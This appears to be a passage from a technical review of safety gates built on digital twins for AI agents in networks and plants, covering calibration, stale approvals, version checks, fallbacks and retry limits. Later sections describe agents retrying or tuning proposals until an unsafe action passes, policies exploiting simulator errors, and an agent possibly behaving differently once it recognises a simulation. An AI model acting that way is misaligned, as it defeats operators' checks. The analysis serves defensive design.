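With a fixed radius, such as the 11.0% in the hardware test, the guarantee depends on future errors resembling past ones. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) calls the formal condition exchangeability, which means that the past and future errors are equally likely to occur in any order. A network that gets busier every month breaks this condition, because later errors differ systematically from earlier ones.

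A radius that keeps adjusting needs a weaker condition. Adding up the adjustments over $T$ decisions gives

$$\text{share of misses} = \alpha + \frac{q_{T+1} - q_1}{\eta T}$$

Let $B$ be the largest error that can occur. Once the radius exceeds $B$, no prediction can miss and the radius shrinks again, so it never exceeds $B + \eta$. Therefore

$$\text{share of misses} \le \alpha + \frac{B + \eta}{\eta T}$$

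The same limit applies to false passes. The gate approves an action only if every outcome in the range is safe, so any unsafe outcome of an approved action lies outside the range and counts as a miss. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) proves a result of this kind for the method that OpenTwin's gate builds on, and it holds in the long run no matter how the data change.

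The guarantee is weak for early decisions. With $B = 1$ and a step of 0.01, the extra term is $101/T$. After 100 decisions it exceeds 1, so the guarantee would hold even if every prediction missed. After 10,000 decisions it is about one percentage point. A larger step makes the guarantee useful after fewer decisions, but the radius changes more sharply. With a step of 0.1, one miss widens an 11% radius to 20%.

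The proof also assumes that the software scores the action it predicted, and Zhang and colleagues found that this can fail. In one open-source 5G system, the base station's software confirmed control commands without passing them to the scheduler. The gate would then compare an action's predicted result with a network where the action had never been applied. If doing nothing happened to give a similar result, the radius would shrink on false evidence. They also found two protocol versions in which the same confirmation byte has different meanings, so an xApp could receive a failure report for a command that had worked. On a second 5G system, they checked the scheduler itself and found that it allocated exactly the commanded number of resource blocks.

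### Average coverage and individual actions

A budget of 10% limits how often the predicted range is wrong across all decisions, so an individual approved action can still have more than a 10% chance of being unsafe. Suppose a network makes 900 decisions about phones in clear view of the base station and 100 about phones behind buildings. If the range is wrong for 9 decisions in the first group and 91 in the second, the overall rate is 10% and the budget is met, even though the rate for phones behind buildings is 91%.

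Network twins do have errors this uneven. *Learn to Augment Network Simulators Towards Digital Network Twins* (2023) reports that the gap between a simulator and a real network depends strongly on the network's state. Ruah and colleagues' 2025 review of the gap between twins and real networks gives an example from a simulated city. The twin's predictions of the best direction for a radio beam were far off for devices without a line of sight. Correcting the training for the twin's average error gave worse results for these devices than ignoring the twin. Separate corrections for devices with and without a line of sight reduced the errors across the whole area.

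A gate could likewise keep a separate radius for each situation, but it would then have fewer past errors from which to set each one. At a budget of 5%, conformal prediction needs at least 19 past errors to set a finite radius. An operator who sorts decisions by signal quality, load and type of action could easily have fewer than 19 for some situations.

Dividing the error by the prediction can also make a single radius fit some predictions badly. If the twin is typically wrong by 4 Mbps at any speed, the error is 4% of a 100 Mbps prediction but almost 12% of a 34 Mbps prediction. A radius learned mostly on strong signals would then be too narrow near a floor of 30 Mbps, where an error is most likely to change the gate's decision.

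Null actions can also distort the average. OpenTwin scores whatever the network did, even if it did nothing, and the effect of doing nothing is probably easier to predict. If 90 of 100 decisions are null actions with accurate predictions, the predictions for all ten real actions could miss without exceeding a budget of 10%.

### After the network changes

A sudden change can cause a run of false passes before the radius becomes wide enough to prevent them. For example, a new source of interference might make throughput 30% lower than the twin predicts. The radius starts at 11%, the floor is 30 Mbps, and an xApp keeps proposing an action with a predicted throughput of 40 Mbps. The low end of the range is 35.6 Mbps, so the gate approves the action, but the network delivers 28 Mbps. Each miss widens the radius by 0.9 points. The gate refuses the action only once the radius passes 25%, after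 16 consecutive false passes. If the network makes thousands of decisions a day, these 16 hardly affect the long-run average.

In their tests, Zhang and colleagues found that coverage fell short of its target after the network drifted. In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), Gibbs and Candès bound the error over shorter periods. To derive a result about coverage at a given time, they must also assume that the chance of a miss changes smoothly with the width of the range. Even then, the bound depends on how much the data shift, so it can't rule out a period of poor coverage after an abrupt change. OpenTwin also has a drift detector that rebuilds the twin when evidence of a mismatch accumulates. On the radio hardware, it detected each of two sudden changes after two reports, but an approval issued before the change could still be out of date.

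### False passes against false refusals

Widening the radius prevents some false passes but causes more false refusals. The right radius depends on how bad each mistake is. If a false pass is 50 times as bad as a false refusal, approving an action is worthwhile only when its chance of being unsafe is below 1 in 51, or about 2%.

OpenTwin strongly favours refusing actions. Zhang and colleagues tested budgets from 5% to 30%, and the rate of false approvals was at most about a tenth of the budget. But an energy-saving xApp behind the gate achieved only about 40% of the saving possible with perfect foresight. Even with a budget of 30%, the gate approved only a fifth of the proposals from a policy they had trained in the twin to put idle cells to sleep. For comparison, it approved 0.3% of the proposals from a policy they built to be unsafe, which switched off the busiest cell.

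Part of this caution comes from the symmetric range. An outcome far better than predicted counts as a miss and widens the radius, although it poses no danger to a throughput floor. At 35 dB the twin underestimated the throughput, and a slightly larger error would have made an adjusting gate even stricter when it was already too strict. For a simple floor, an engineer could count only errors where the network does worse than predicted. The gate would then approve more actions under the same limit on dangerous misses.

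Zhang and colleagues report that 92.3% of the actions the gate approved were safe, so about one in 13 was not. The false-approval rate can still be very low if it is measured as a share of all decisions, including refusals, as it is in the guarantee. Suppose a gate considers 1,000 actions and approves 130, of which 10 turn out to be unsafe. The unsafe approvals are 1% of decisions but 7.7% of approvals. An operator deciding how far to trust an approval needs the second figure, which the guarantee doesn't limit.

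An operator also cannot get strict safety just by setting a tiny budget. Matching the 99.999% reliability expected of networks would require a budget of 1 in 100,000, and conformal prediction would then need at least 99,999 past errors from comparable conditions to set a finite radius. A twin in a changing network may never collect that many.

### Using the disagreement between twins

A single radius is too wide for actions the twin predicts well and too narrow for those it predicts badly. In *A Bayesian Framework for Digital Twin-Based Control, Monitoring, and Data Collection*, Ruah, Simeone and Al-Hashimi (2022) estimate the uncertainty separately for each action. Engineers first give every possible version of the twin a probability, called the prior. Measurements from the network then raise the probability of the versions that fit them and lower that of the others. Software draws several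 twins according to the updated probabilities and runs the same action in each. The twins' predictions disagree more where data are scarce, so their disagreement indicates how uncertain the prediction is for that action.

A gate could use this disagreement when deciding whether to approve an action. Suppose the floor is 30 Mbps, and 18 of 20 twins predict 40 Mbps for an action while the other two predict 25. A gate that checked only the average, 38.5, would approve the action. If the gate instead required 95% of the twins to predict a value above the floor, it would reject the action, because only 90% do. It could still approve another action for which all the twins predict 32.

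The 2022 study tested the forecasts that such a gate would need, but not the gate itself. Four simulated sensors shared a radio channel to one receiver, and the twin predicted how many data packets they would lose over the next one to ten steps. The Bayesian forecasts, drawn from 20 twins, were about as accurate as those from the single most probable twin. However, the single twin's forecasts were overconfident, increasingly so for longer forecasts, while the confidence of the Bayesian forecasts closely matched how often they were right. The Bayesian forecasts took 20 times as many simulated runs, which would be a serious burden for an xApp.

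With only ten recorded steps, agents trained across many twins also achieved 20% higher throughput than agents trained in one, but the advantage disappeared with more data. Disagreement between twins was also somewhat better than a single twin at revealing a disconnected sensor. With 20 recorded steps and a threshold that caught 75% of the faults, it raised false alarms 30% of the time, compared with 34% for the single twin.

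These experiments gave the Bayesian method an advantage, because the "real" network was another simulation and the twins already had its correct structure. They contained the exact rule by which a sensor's buffer fills and empties, and had to learn only the probabilities of new packets and successful transmissions. In a real city, every candidate twin might lack the same new building. They would all predict a strong signal where the building blocks it, and the method would treat their agreement as certainty. In their later review, Ruah and colleagues acknowledge that the benefits depend on a reasonable prior and a reasonable model of the environment.

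The prior can matter a great deal when there is little data. In the simulated channel, when two sensors transmitted at once, both packets got through 20% of the time and only one got through the rest of the time. In four such attempts, there is a 41% chance of never seeing both get through. If that happened, the average twin's probability of both getting through would be about 0.25% with the very weak prior used in the study, and 14% with a prior that treats all the possible outcomes as equally likely. With the weaker prior, most of the twins would therefore make the same error.

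Calibration catches such errors because it measures how far past predictions were from the network's actual behavior, whatever the cause. An engineer can combine the two methods by dividing each past error by the spread of the twins' predictions at the time. If 90% of the errors are less than twice the spread, the gate uses a range of twice the current spread on either side of the best estimate. The margin is then 4 Mbps for an action on which the twins differ by 2 Mbps, and 16 Mbps for one on which they differ by 8 Mbps. The missing building would still cause false passes at first, but the resulting errors would widen later ranges.

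## Approvals that go out of date and monitoring after the action

A gate's safety margin allows for errors in the twin's forecast, but not for changes to the system between the check and the action. The system may change while the check runs, as the laboratory heaters did while the language model was still generating a command. The twin's data may already be old when the check starts, or another agent may act first. In each case, a forecast that was correct for the state the software tested can be wrong for the state in which the command arrives.

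### Two agents and one link

Suppose a link between two routers can carry 100 megabits per second and now carries 70. An energy-saving agent proposes moving 20 onto it so that it can switch off another link. A traffic agent proposes moving another 20 onto it to relieve a congested route. The twin tests each proposal against the present load and predicts 90 both times, so the gate approves both. When both agents act, the link receives 110 megabits per second, 10 more than it can carry. The excess fills a 5-megabit buffer in half a second, and the router then starts dropping packets.

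A wider margin doesn't solve this. If the gate allows for a forecast error of 5%, it still approves both proposals, because 94.5 is below 100. If it leaves room for another agent to add 20, it refuses both, although the link has room for one.

The gate can instead count each approved action as if it had already taken effect. It approves the energy-saving agent's proposal and records a load of 90. The traffic agent's proposal would raise the load to 110, so the gate rejects it. This works only if the gate handles proposals one at a time. If each one needed a 164-second simulation, the average on Ko and Lin's sorting lines, the gate could handle only about 22 an hour. Each reservation also needs an expiry time, or an agent that crashed after its approval would hold its 20 megabits indefinitely.

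Reductions need more caution. If an agent has approval to move 30 megabits off the link and the gate counts the reduction at once, the recorded load falls to 40 and another agent can get approval to add 50. If the reduction never happens, the link has to carry 120. It is safer to count increases on approval and reductions only after measurements confirm them. Some effects, such as radio interference, don't simply add up, so the twin may have to test every combination of pending actions that could take effect, which is up to 1,023 combinations for ten actions.

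Somebody also has to decide which agent gets the remaining capacity. *Agentic AI-RAN* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fixed order of priority for mobile networks, with safety and compliance first, then restoring promised service levels, then efficiency. Under that order, the traffic agent would go first. The design also locks shared resources so that agents change them one at a time. Belter and Głąbowski leave open how to rank two controllers that are equally critical or whose objectives have no common scale.

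### Conditions attached to an approval

An approval can include the conditions under which it is valid. *Embodied AI in 6G Networks* (Sajid, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for robots that receive forecasts from a twin over a mobile network. Each update includes a time stamp, the synchronisation interval, the model version and the prediction's uncertainty. Before moving, the robot compares the update's age and uncertainty with limits for that action. If either is too high, the robot discards the forecast and relies on its own sensors or on conservative control.

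Sajid and colleagues give no numerical limits, but simple geometry shows how an engineer might set one. If a robot has clearance $c$, the twin's position estimate was uncertain by $u$ when it was made, and the distance to an obstacle can shrink at speed $v$, the twin can be at most this old:

$$A_{\max} = \frac{c-u}{v}$$

If a robot moves at 2 metres per second with 0.3 metres of clearance and an uncertainty of 0.1 metres, a forecast is usable for only 0.1 seconds. If the robot is only choosing an aisle and can tolerate an error of 10 metres, the forecast is usable for about 5 seconds. Higher uncertainty shortens this limit, and at 0.3 metres even a new forecast is useless for the tight manoeuvre.

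Under the proposal, the twin would also be synchronised more often near hazards or during rapid motion, and less often in steady operation. The paper's simulation doesn't test this design. In the simulation, 20 to 50 robots share radio and computing capacity, and a local safety rule removes unsafe actions.

For slower decisions in mobile networks, *Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control* (Liu, Ma and Tafazolli, 2026) uses hand-chosen maximum data ages of 30 seconds for energy saving and 10 seconds for protecting slices, which are shares of the network set aside for particular services. In some of the paper's experiments, the software checked the age only when a proposal arrived. The limit has to apply at the moment of action, because an energy-saving proposal based on 29-second-old data would pass the check on arrival but be past the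 limit on release if the software took the typical 1.8 seconds to collect further evidence and decide.

Age is only a rough guide to whether a forecast still holds. Data from 25 seconds ago may be fine on a quiet night, while data from 2 seconds ago is useless if somebody has just switched off a neighbouring cell. Belter and Głąbowski propose recording the assumptions behind each decision and re-evaluating it when one of them changes. The energy-saving agent's approval could include the assumption that the link carries no more than 80 megabits per second when the command arrives. After the traffic agent has moved its 20 megabits per second, the load is 90, so the assumption is false and the approval lapses, even if it is recent.

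Knowing which assumptions to record is difficult because nobody can read them directly out of a neural network or a language model. Belter and Głąbowski suggest four other sources: external constraints, a record of the situation at the time of the decision, methods that approximate the model's reasoning, and observation of its behaviour in operation. They acknowledge that the list of assumptions may still be incomplete or inaccurate. For example, if nobody has recorded that switching off a cell depends on its neighbour staying on, the neighbour's failure won't trigger a new check. This design, too, has no experimental results.

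### Checking again at the moment of release

Liu and colleagues tested only whether anyone had changed the resource since the approval. Their software gives each managed resource a version number, which rises with every change. The gate records the number when it evaluates a proposal. Just before the command goes out, an adapter, the software that passes commands to the network, compares that number with the current one and rejects the command if they differ. The adapter compares the numbers, makes the change and raises the version number in one indivisible step, so no other command can change the resource partway through.

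Applied to the link, with both proposals approved at version 17, the steps would be as follows.

| Event | Version afterwards | Load afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The gate approves both proposals | 17 | 70 |
| The energy-saving agent's command expects version 17, and the adapter applies it | 18 | 90 |
| The traffic agent's command expects version 17, and the adapter refuses it | 18 | 90 |
| The gate checks the traffic agent's proposal again, predicts 110 and refuses it | 18 | 90 |

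The researchers tested the check on an emulated radio network, with scripts in place of AI agents. They made 14 attempts to set up a race in which the resource changed between approval and release. Thirteen were valid trials, and the adapter rejected the outdated command in all 13. It also applied all 13 commands in control runs without an interfering change, so it wasn't rejecting everything.

With 95% confidence, the thirteen trials rule out only failure rates above about 21%. The stronger reason to trust the mechanism is its logic, since two version numbers either match or don't. The trials mainly show that the software implements this comparison correctly. But the check is reliable only if every change raises the version number. A technician who reconfigures a router without going through the adapter could leave the version at 17. Traffic can also grow from 70 to 85 without any command,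 and an approved increase of 20 would then overload the link even though the version still matched. The version check therefore needs to be paired with a fresh measurement of the load.

The approval must also be tied to the version of the right resource. If the two agents change settings on different routers, each router has its own version number and both commands pass. The gate would have to detect that both changes affect the same link and attach the link's version to both approvals.

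A lease gives one agent temporary exclusive use of a resource. In a further experiment by Liu and colleagues, leases didn't raise the version numbers, so the version check couldn't detect them. In 66 of 72 four-minute runs, a command went out while another source held the lease. The researchers then added a guard that reserved the affected resources for each command and refused any command that overlapped with a lease or another reservation. The guard refused all 259 observed attempts to send a command during another source's lease, and no such command went out in any of the 72 runs.

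The guard lowered the share of ordinary requests that succeeded by about 8 percentage points, although some of the successes without it had broken a lease. It also refused 368 requests from sources that held the lease, because it didn't check whose lease it was. An engineer could correct that error without weakening the protection.

A refusal also leaves the agent's task undone. In another emulation, the researchers compared two ways for a scripted controller to respond when the version had changed. The controller either waited for its next scheduled decision or immediately read the current state, recalculated its command and sent it. The immediate response raised the share of data transfers that finished on time from 77.3% to 89.9%, with about 6% more commands. All 343 recalculated commands went through.

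Resending the old command is much less useful. In a separate offline test, scripts that resubmitted a repairable proposal unchanged resolved none of 720 cases within the 24-attempt limit. Scripts that used the stated reason for the refusal resolved all of them safely within three attempts. The same design allowed at most three retries by default and handed a case to a person after two resubmissions in a row without progress.

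### How much time a check can take

When a command takes effect, the age of the data behind it is the age of the measurements at the start plus the time taken to plan the command, check it in the twin and deliver it. *Foundation Model-Driven Agentic AI for 6G* (Ghassemi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the last three of these delays in a system where a language model turns an operator's goals into tasks for small machine-learning agents. Planning took up to 0.85 seconds in 95% of cases, the twin's check took 85 milliseconds per command, and delivery took about 3 milliseconds.

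If the software reads the network's state before the language model starts to plan, the data could be more than 0.9 seconds old when the command goes out. Reading the state again just before the twin's check reduces that to about 0.09 seconds, so an engineer can have approvals based on much newer data without a faster model or a faster twin.

These times come from an emulation on a single workstation and leave out transport through a real network. They also don't measure how well the design's simplified twin checks commands, and Ghassemi and colleagues don't report how many harmful commands it caught.

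Even so, 85 milliseconds is too long for the fastest xApps, which have 10 milliseconds for a whole control cycle. Ghassemi and colleagues keep functions such as scheduling and beam steering out of the twin. One step of their local radio agent takes 0.21 milliseconds, so it could take about 400 steps during one check. The language model sets a goal or policy, which the twin can check because there are seconds or minutes to do so. The local agents then choose the individual actions. If the twin can't finish in time, the software rejects the command and uses a safe fallback.

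This division leaves a gap in protection. The twin may approve the goal of better coverage at the edge of a cell, but the local agent later chooses power levels and beam directions in radio conditions the twin never tested. Those actions need limits that software can check almost instantly, such as a maximum transmission power.

The version check, which is the final check before release, took up to 1.65 seconds in 99% of cases on the small computer that Liu and colleagues used. That is fast enough for their system, which makes decisions over seconds to minutes, but too slow for an xApp. A proposal therefore needs enough time before its deadline for both the simulation and this check.

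### Comparing the forecast with the result

After a command takes effect, software can subtract the twin's prediction $\hat{x}_t$ from the measurement $x_t$:

$$r_t = x_t - \hat{x}_t$$

If the twin predicted 8.6 bar in the pump's vessel and the sensor reads 8.75, the difference, or residual, is 0.15 bar. Whether this matters depends on how large the residuals usually are and how they change over time.

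*AgenticTwin* (Hasan, Ghanta and colleagues, 2026) used residuals to detect faulty sensors. Its twin predicts temperature, dew point and humidity at a German weather station from past readings, the time of day and the season, combined with known physical relations. The measurements are real and were taken every ten minutes over eight months. The researchers added artificial faults, in which readings jumped suddenly, drifted slowly away from the true value, froze, or repeated data from an earlier period. A classifier received the readings, predictions and residuals and had to identify the faults.

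The best of nine classifiers, a simple neural network, found 95% of the faults when at most one occurred at a time, with almost no false alarms. When several could occur together, it found 90%, and 99% of its alarms were correct. Its F1 scores, which combine the share of faults found with the share of alarms that were correct, were 0.98 and 0.94. The support vector machine, another standard method, found only 40% of the faults in both tests.

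False alarms would probably be a bigger problem in normal operation than in the tests. The published accuracy figures imply that about half of the readings in the single-fault test contained a fault, whereas a working station has far fewer faulty readings. The best result is rounded, so its false-alarm rate could be as high as about 0.5%. At that rate, if only one reading in 1,000 were faulty, there would be about five false alarms for every fault found.

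In AgenticTwin, language-model agents then explain the alarm, look up similar past cases and recommend a remedy. Giving the agents a small file about the types of fault raised the average similarity between their diagnoses and a set of reference answers from 0.69 to 0.84. Another language model wrote those answers, so the score doesn't show whether an operator would find the fault sooner.

The experiment tested sensor faults, not the effects of an agent's actions. The station's commands don't change the weather, but an agent's commands change how a pump runs, so if the twin missed a command, a successful action would look like a fault. To find the cause of a residual, an engineer can compare periods with and without agent actions. A residual that appears only when the agent raises the pump's speed suggests that the model leaves out an effect of speed. If the residual is the same at every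 speed, a second pressure gauge can show whether the sensor is wrong.

Delayed effects make monitoring harder in a network, where a change may harm service only after several other changes have followed. He et al. therefore propose keeping a record of each action whose effects are still pending. Software would wait for a fixed period before counting the action as a success, and would attribute late damage to the action that caused it instead of the most recent one.

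### Deciding whether to resynchronise

When the residual grows, OpenTwin resynchronises the twin with the measurements. Resynchronising removes the residual whether the twin or the sensor was wrong, so it can hide a fault.

Suppose the pressure sensor on the vessel drifts and reads 0.01 bar lower each day. If software adjusts the twin to match the sensor every night, the daily residual stays at 0.01 bar, too small to look suspicious. After 40 days, the true pressure is 0.4 bar higher than both the sensor and the twin indicate. An action that should bring the vessel to 8.6 bar then brings it to 9.0 bar, the limit. Comparing the sensor with an independent gauge, or with a twin left unadjusted since the last calibration, would reveal the drift. AgenticTwin could have a similar weakness, since its predictions rely partly on past readings from the same sensors.

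Ghassemi and colleagues look for gradual changes in the agents themselves. Software compares an agent's recent inputs and outputs with those from its training and raises an alarm only if a significant difference persists. Waiting longer before raising the alarm reduces false alarms, but it also lets an agent that no longer suits the network make more decisions. After an alarm, the software recalibrates the agent's inputs, then retrains the agent on recent data. If that fails, it switches to another agent, or to a simple rule-based policy if no suitable agent exists. In the emulation, artificial drift triggered the alarm and the software went through the steps up to switching agents. They leave the choice of test, threshold and waiting period for a real network to later work.

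### Continuing without the twin

He and colleagues let the network continue without the twin if the twin is unavailable or differs from the real network by more than a threshold. The agent then uses only live measurements. If the twin has drifted, the agent also makes smaller changes and applies stricter limits on predicted risk. It starts using the twin again when conditions stabilise.

In a simulated network of 12 cells, removing the twin from the agents had a moderate effect on average but a pronounced one in rare conditions, such as a sudden crowd of users. This suggests a weakness in the fallback, because the twin is most likely to drift past the threshold when traffic changes rapidly, which is also when the agent benefits most from having it. He and colleagues suggest using the twin to prepare responses to such events in advance, so that a tested response is available if the twin later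 drops out. Their experiment removed the twin from the start, so it doesn't show whether the agent would notice the drift in time and switch safely.

### Undoing an action

If an action turns out worse than predicted, software may be able to restore the previous settings. Before approving a reversible action, Liu and colleagues' system requires a rollback procedure that is available, still valid and meant for the right resource. They point out that having such a procedure doesn't prove that the physical system can recover. Restoring a router's old configuration doesn't reconnect the calls that the change cut off, and slowing the pump doesn't repair a damaged vessel.

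Rollback is also a poor substitute for a prior check. Liu and colleagues simulated a controller that acted first and reversed the action if later evidence counted against it. For both energy saving and slice protection, no setting they tried passed their test for keeping unsafe actions within 5% of decision periods. They counted an unsafe action even if the controller later reversed it, which is reasonable because the harm may already have happened.

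A rollback can go out of date just as an approval can. If another agent has changed the same configuration in the meantime, restoring the old file also deletes that agent's change. The rollback should therefore go through the same version check as any other command.

Repeated reversals can be harmful too. Suppose both agents on the overloaded link notice the problem and withdraw their traffic. The load falls to 70, each sees room for 20, and both add their traffic again. He and colleagues forbid an agent from reversing a recent change for a set time unless a hard safety limit requires it. This slows the cycle, and the researchers' locks on shared resources then make the agents add their traffic back one at a time.

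### Simplex and the switch to a safer controller

The Simplex architecture protects a system even if every earlier approval was wrong. Its advanced controller can be a neural network or an AI agent that nobody can fully verify, because the guarantee depends on a monitor and a simpler backup controller that engineers can verify.

The monitor has to switch while the simple controller can still recover. Let $p_{\max}$ be the pressure limit, $v$ the fastest possible rise in pressure, $\tau_m$ the time between readings, and $\tau_f$ the time the simple controller needs to stop the rise. The monitor must then switch at

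$$p_{\text{switch}} = p_{\max} - v\,(\tau_m + \tau_f)$$

Suppose a vessel has a limit of 9 bar, its pressure can rise by at most 0.05 bar per second, the monitor gets a reading every 2 seconds, and stopping the rise takes 4 seconds. The pressure could rise by 0.3 bar in those 6 seconds, so the monitor must switch to the simple fallback controller at 8.7 bar. An approved action that brings the vessel to 8.6 bar can go ahead. If another controller starts heating the vessel and the pressure can rise by 0.1 bar per second, the switching point falls to 8.4 bar, and the same action would trigger the fallback. Holding the last approved flow may be enough after a refusal, but it wouldn't stop the rise here, so the simple controller has to slow the pump.

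The monitor works from measurements, so it can run without an up-to-date forecast from the twin. It does need a reliable sensor and a correct value for the fastest possible rise. If engineers take that value from the twin, the twin's errors carry over to the monitor.

A network is harder to protect this way because many controllers share it. Belter and Głąbowski describe an extension called Distributed Simplex, in which each agent has its own safety mechanism and the safety of the whole system follows from how these mechanisms interact. They consider networks a harder case because the controllers come from different developers and work at different speeds.

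A cautious monitor can also prevent the agent from doing much. Liu and colleagues simulated a gate modelled on Simplex, which refused actions that would leave too little spare capacity. For energy saving, unsafe actions occurred in 0.23% of decision periods with the gate, compared with 0.97% with their own system, but the gate's energy-saving score was about a third of their system's.

In slice protection, the Simplex-style gate's best-scoring setting required 80% spare capacity plus a margin of at least 20% for the action's risk. This left no room for any load, and the gate let through at most 158 actions in 15.6 million decision periods. It still met the slices' service targets slightly more often than the researchers' own system, 85.59% of the time against 85.34%. But it handed 15% of the decisions to people, and the simulation modelled this as taking no effort and causing no delay.

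## How an unsafe action can pass the check

A gate that stops 98% of unsafe proposals still lets some through, and an agent that can try again gets several chances. If each unsafe proposal has a 2% chance of passing and the agent makes six independent attempts, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.98^6 \approx 11\%$$

Six attempts is what Vyas and Mercangöz allowed in their path-finding experiment, counting the first.

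### Retrying until a proposal passes

An operator also needs to know what share of approved actions are unsafe, which depends on how hard the task is. Suppose a gate passes every safe proposal and 2% of unsafe ones. On an easy task, where 90% of the agent's proposals are safe, about 0.2% of approvals are unsafe. On a hard task, where only 5% are safe, the share rises to about 28%.

If half of the tasks are easy and half are hard, about 2% of first-attempt approvals are unsafe. By the sixth attempt, the agent has finished nearly all the easy tasks. Mostly hard ones remain, and 28% of approvals on that attempt are unsafe. An approval after five refusals is therefore much less reliable than a first-attempt approval from the same gate.

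*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this effect in programming. Language models wrote short programs, and the benchmark's ordinary tests served as the gate. A larger set of hidden tests then identified wrong programs that had passed. The rate of false passes rose with the number of attempts, because the later passes came from harder tasks. Weaker models also produced more false passes, and extra attempts couldn't make up for this.

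When a correct program counted as a gain of 1 and a false pass as a loss of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared. With a large enough loss, the best limit was zero. In the example with easy and hard tasks, a loss of 4 makes two attempts the best limit, because from the third attempt on, the expected loss on the hard tasks exceeds the expected gain on the few easy ones that remain.

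*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found a similar rise on mathematics problems, where human experts rechecked answers that an automatic checker had accepted. Language-model judges underestimated the checker's errors, so they may be a poor substitute for experts for measuring a gate's false passes.

The attempts in the programming experiment were independent, but a gate that gives reasons for rejecting an action influences the agent's next proposal. If the gate reports that the pressure would reach 9.3 bar against a limit of 9, the agent may propose a much gentler action, or it may propose one that the twin predicts will reach 8.99 bar. In the second case, even a tiny error in the twin is enough to cause a false pass. Withholding the exact figure makes the second outcome less likely but gives the agent less help in finding a safe action.

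### Choosing the action that looks best

An optimiser usually compares many candidates and picks the one with the best prediction, which favours settings whose performance the twin overestimates. Suppose the throughput floor is 30 Mbps and each of 100 candidate settings would really deliver 28 Mbps. The twin's predictions are right on average, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 Mbps. The highest of the 100 predictions is typically about 2.5 standard deviations too high, or about 33 Mbps. A gate that checked only the predicted throughput would therefore approve the chosen setting almost every time, even though all 100 settings fall below the floor.

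A safety margin may not prevent this. With a radius of 11%, as in OpenTwin's hardware test, the prediction has to reach 33.7 Mbps to pass. A setting picked at random has a 0.2% chance of passing, but the best of the 100 has a 19% chance. Engineers therefore need to calibrate the margin on the errors of winning candidates. OpenTwin's gate learns from the actions the network carried out, so its radius should widen to reflect the selection. But those past actions become a misleading guide if the optimiser later compares more candidates, because the winner's average overestimate rises from 1.5 standard deviations with 10 candidates to 3.2 with 1,000.

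*Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) credits the name "optimizer's curse" to a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler. The effect follows from Jensen's inequality. If $J_i$ is the real value of candidate $i$ and $\hat{J}_i$ is an estimate that is right on average, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i \hat{J}_i\big] \;\ge\; \max_i \mathbb{E}\big[\hat{J}_i\big] = \max_i J_i$$

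The left side is the average prediction for the winner, and the right side is the actual value of the best candidate. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) relates this bias to overfitting in machine learning. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applies the same argument to policies trained in simulators and shows that training leads to overestimates of real performance even when the errors in the simulator's physical settings average to zero.

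The curse is weaker when the candidates share the same error. If the twin's predictions are all 2 Mbps too high, choosing the best one doesn't increase that error. The curse is also weaker when the candidates' real results differ by much more than the twin's errors, because the candidate with the best prediction is then usually a good choice.

The size of this bias varied in tests on other kinds of decisions. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) evaluated policies on the same data that software had used to choose them. This overstated their value by 6.9% on one data set and 23.6% on a synthetic one, but not on two others. In simulations for *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026), the bias was moderate with two kinds of prediction model and extreme with a third, gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees.

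### Policies that exploit the simulator

Reinforcement learning searches far more widely than an optimiser with 100 candidates, so it has more chances to find an error that raises the predicted reward. For example, in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, researchers fitted simulators to a million steps of data from each of four standard control tasks, then trained new policies using only the simulators. When they used the conventional fitting method, which makes the recorded data as probable as possible under the simulator, the policies failed in the original environment on three of the four tasks, including swinging up a pendulum.

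A different fitting method trained the simulator together with a critic that scored it and a policy that collected the data. With this method, the policies came close to the best possible result on all four tasks. The "real" tasks were also physics simulations. Exploitation may not explain the whole loss, because a policy can also fail when the simulator had too little relevant data.

A capable agent might also behave differently if it recognises that it is in a simulation. Its good behaviour in a twin would then be weak evidence of how it would behave on the real system. The experiments by Vyas and Mercangöz, Ko and Lin, and Zhang and colleagues did not test whether agents do this.

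### What the remedies cost

A penalty for uncertainty, such as OpenTwin's safety margin, has to grow with the number of candidates. Suppose the operator accepts a 2% chance that at least one unsafe action passes. For a single candidate just below the 30 Mbps floor, a margin of 2.1 standard deviations is enough. With 100 such candidates, each can have only a 0.02% chance of passing, so the margin has to grow to 3.5 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 2 Mbps, this raises the lowest prediction that passes from 34.1 to 37.1 Mbps, and the gate refuses more safe actions.

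Another remedy is to choose the action in one twin and test it in a second twin with independent errors. In the example where every setting really delivers 28 Mbps, the second twin's predictions for the winner average 28, so the winner passes a simple check against the floor only 16% of the time. But if the software submits a new winner after each refusal, the chance that at least one passes reaches 50% after four winners. This check therefore needs a retry limit too, and somebody has to build and maintain the second twin.

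A large separate test set is more reliable than reusing the original data, but it is often too expensive. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* found that bootstrapping, which refits the model on random resamples of the same data, reproduced some of the bias. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* found that a common correction, which fits the prediction model on one part of the data and applies it to another, made the overestimate worse.

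Training in many varied simulators makes it harder for a policy to depend on one simulator's error. Ray also tested a version of his military network agents without the invented scenarios, and it handled an unfamiliar combination of jamming and a failed device less well. This evidence is weak, partly because Ray labels his learning curve "hypothetical". According to *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026), too much variation makes robot policies overcautious, and developers have turned to building more accurate models instead.

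An operator can also correct the simulator with deliberate experiments on the real system. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) sets a budget for actions that depart from the simulator's best policy. Software uses the simulator to compute their expected loss before anyone tries them, but the operator bears the real loss. If the simulator is wrong about a dangerous action, it may also be wrong about the loss from trying it.

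Limiting retries is the easiest remedy, but it leaves more of the hard tasks to the fallback or to a person. The software also has to count every attempt. A planner that repeats a plan without advancing the counter could run forever, as Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of language-model agents in network and IT operations.

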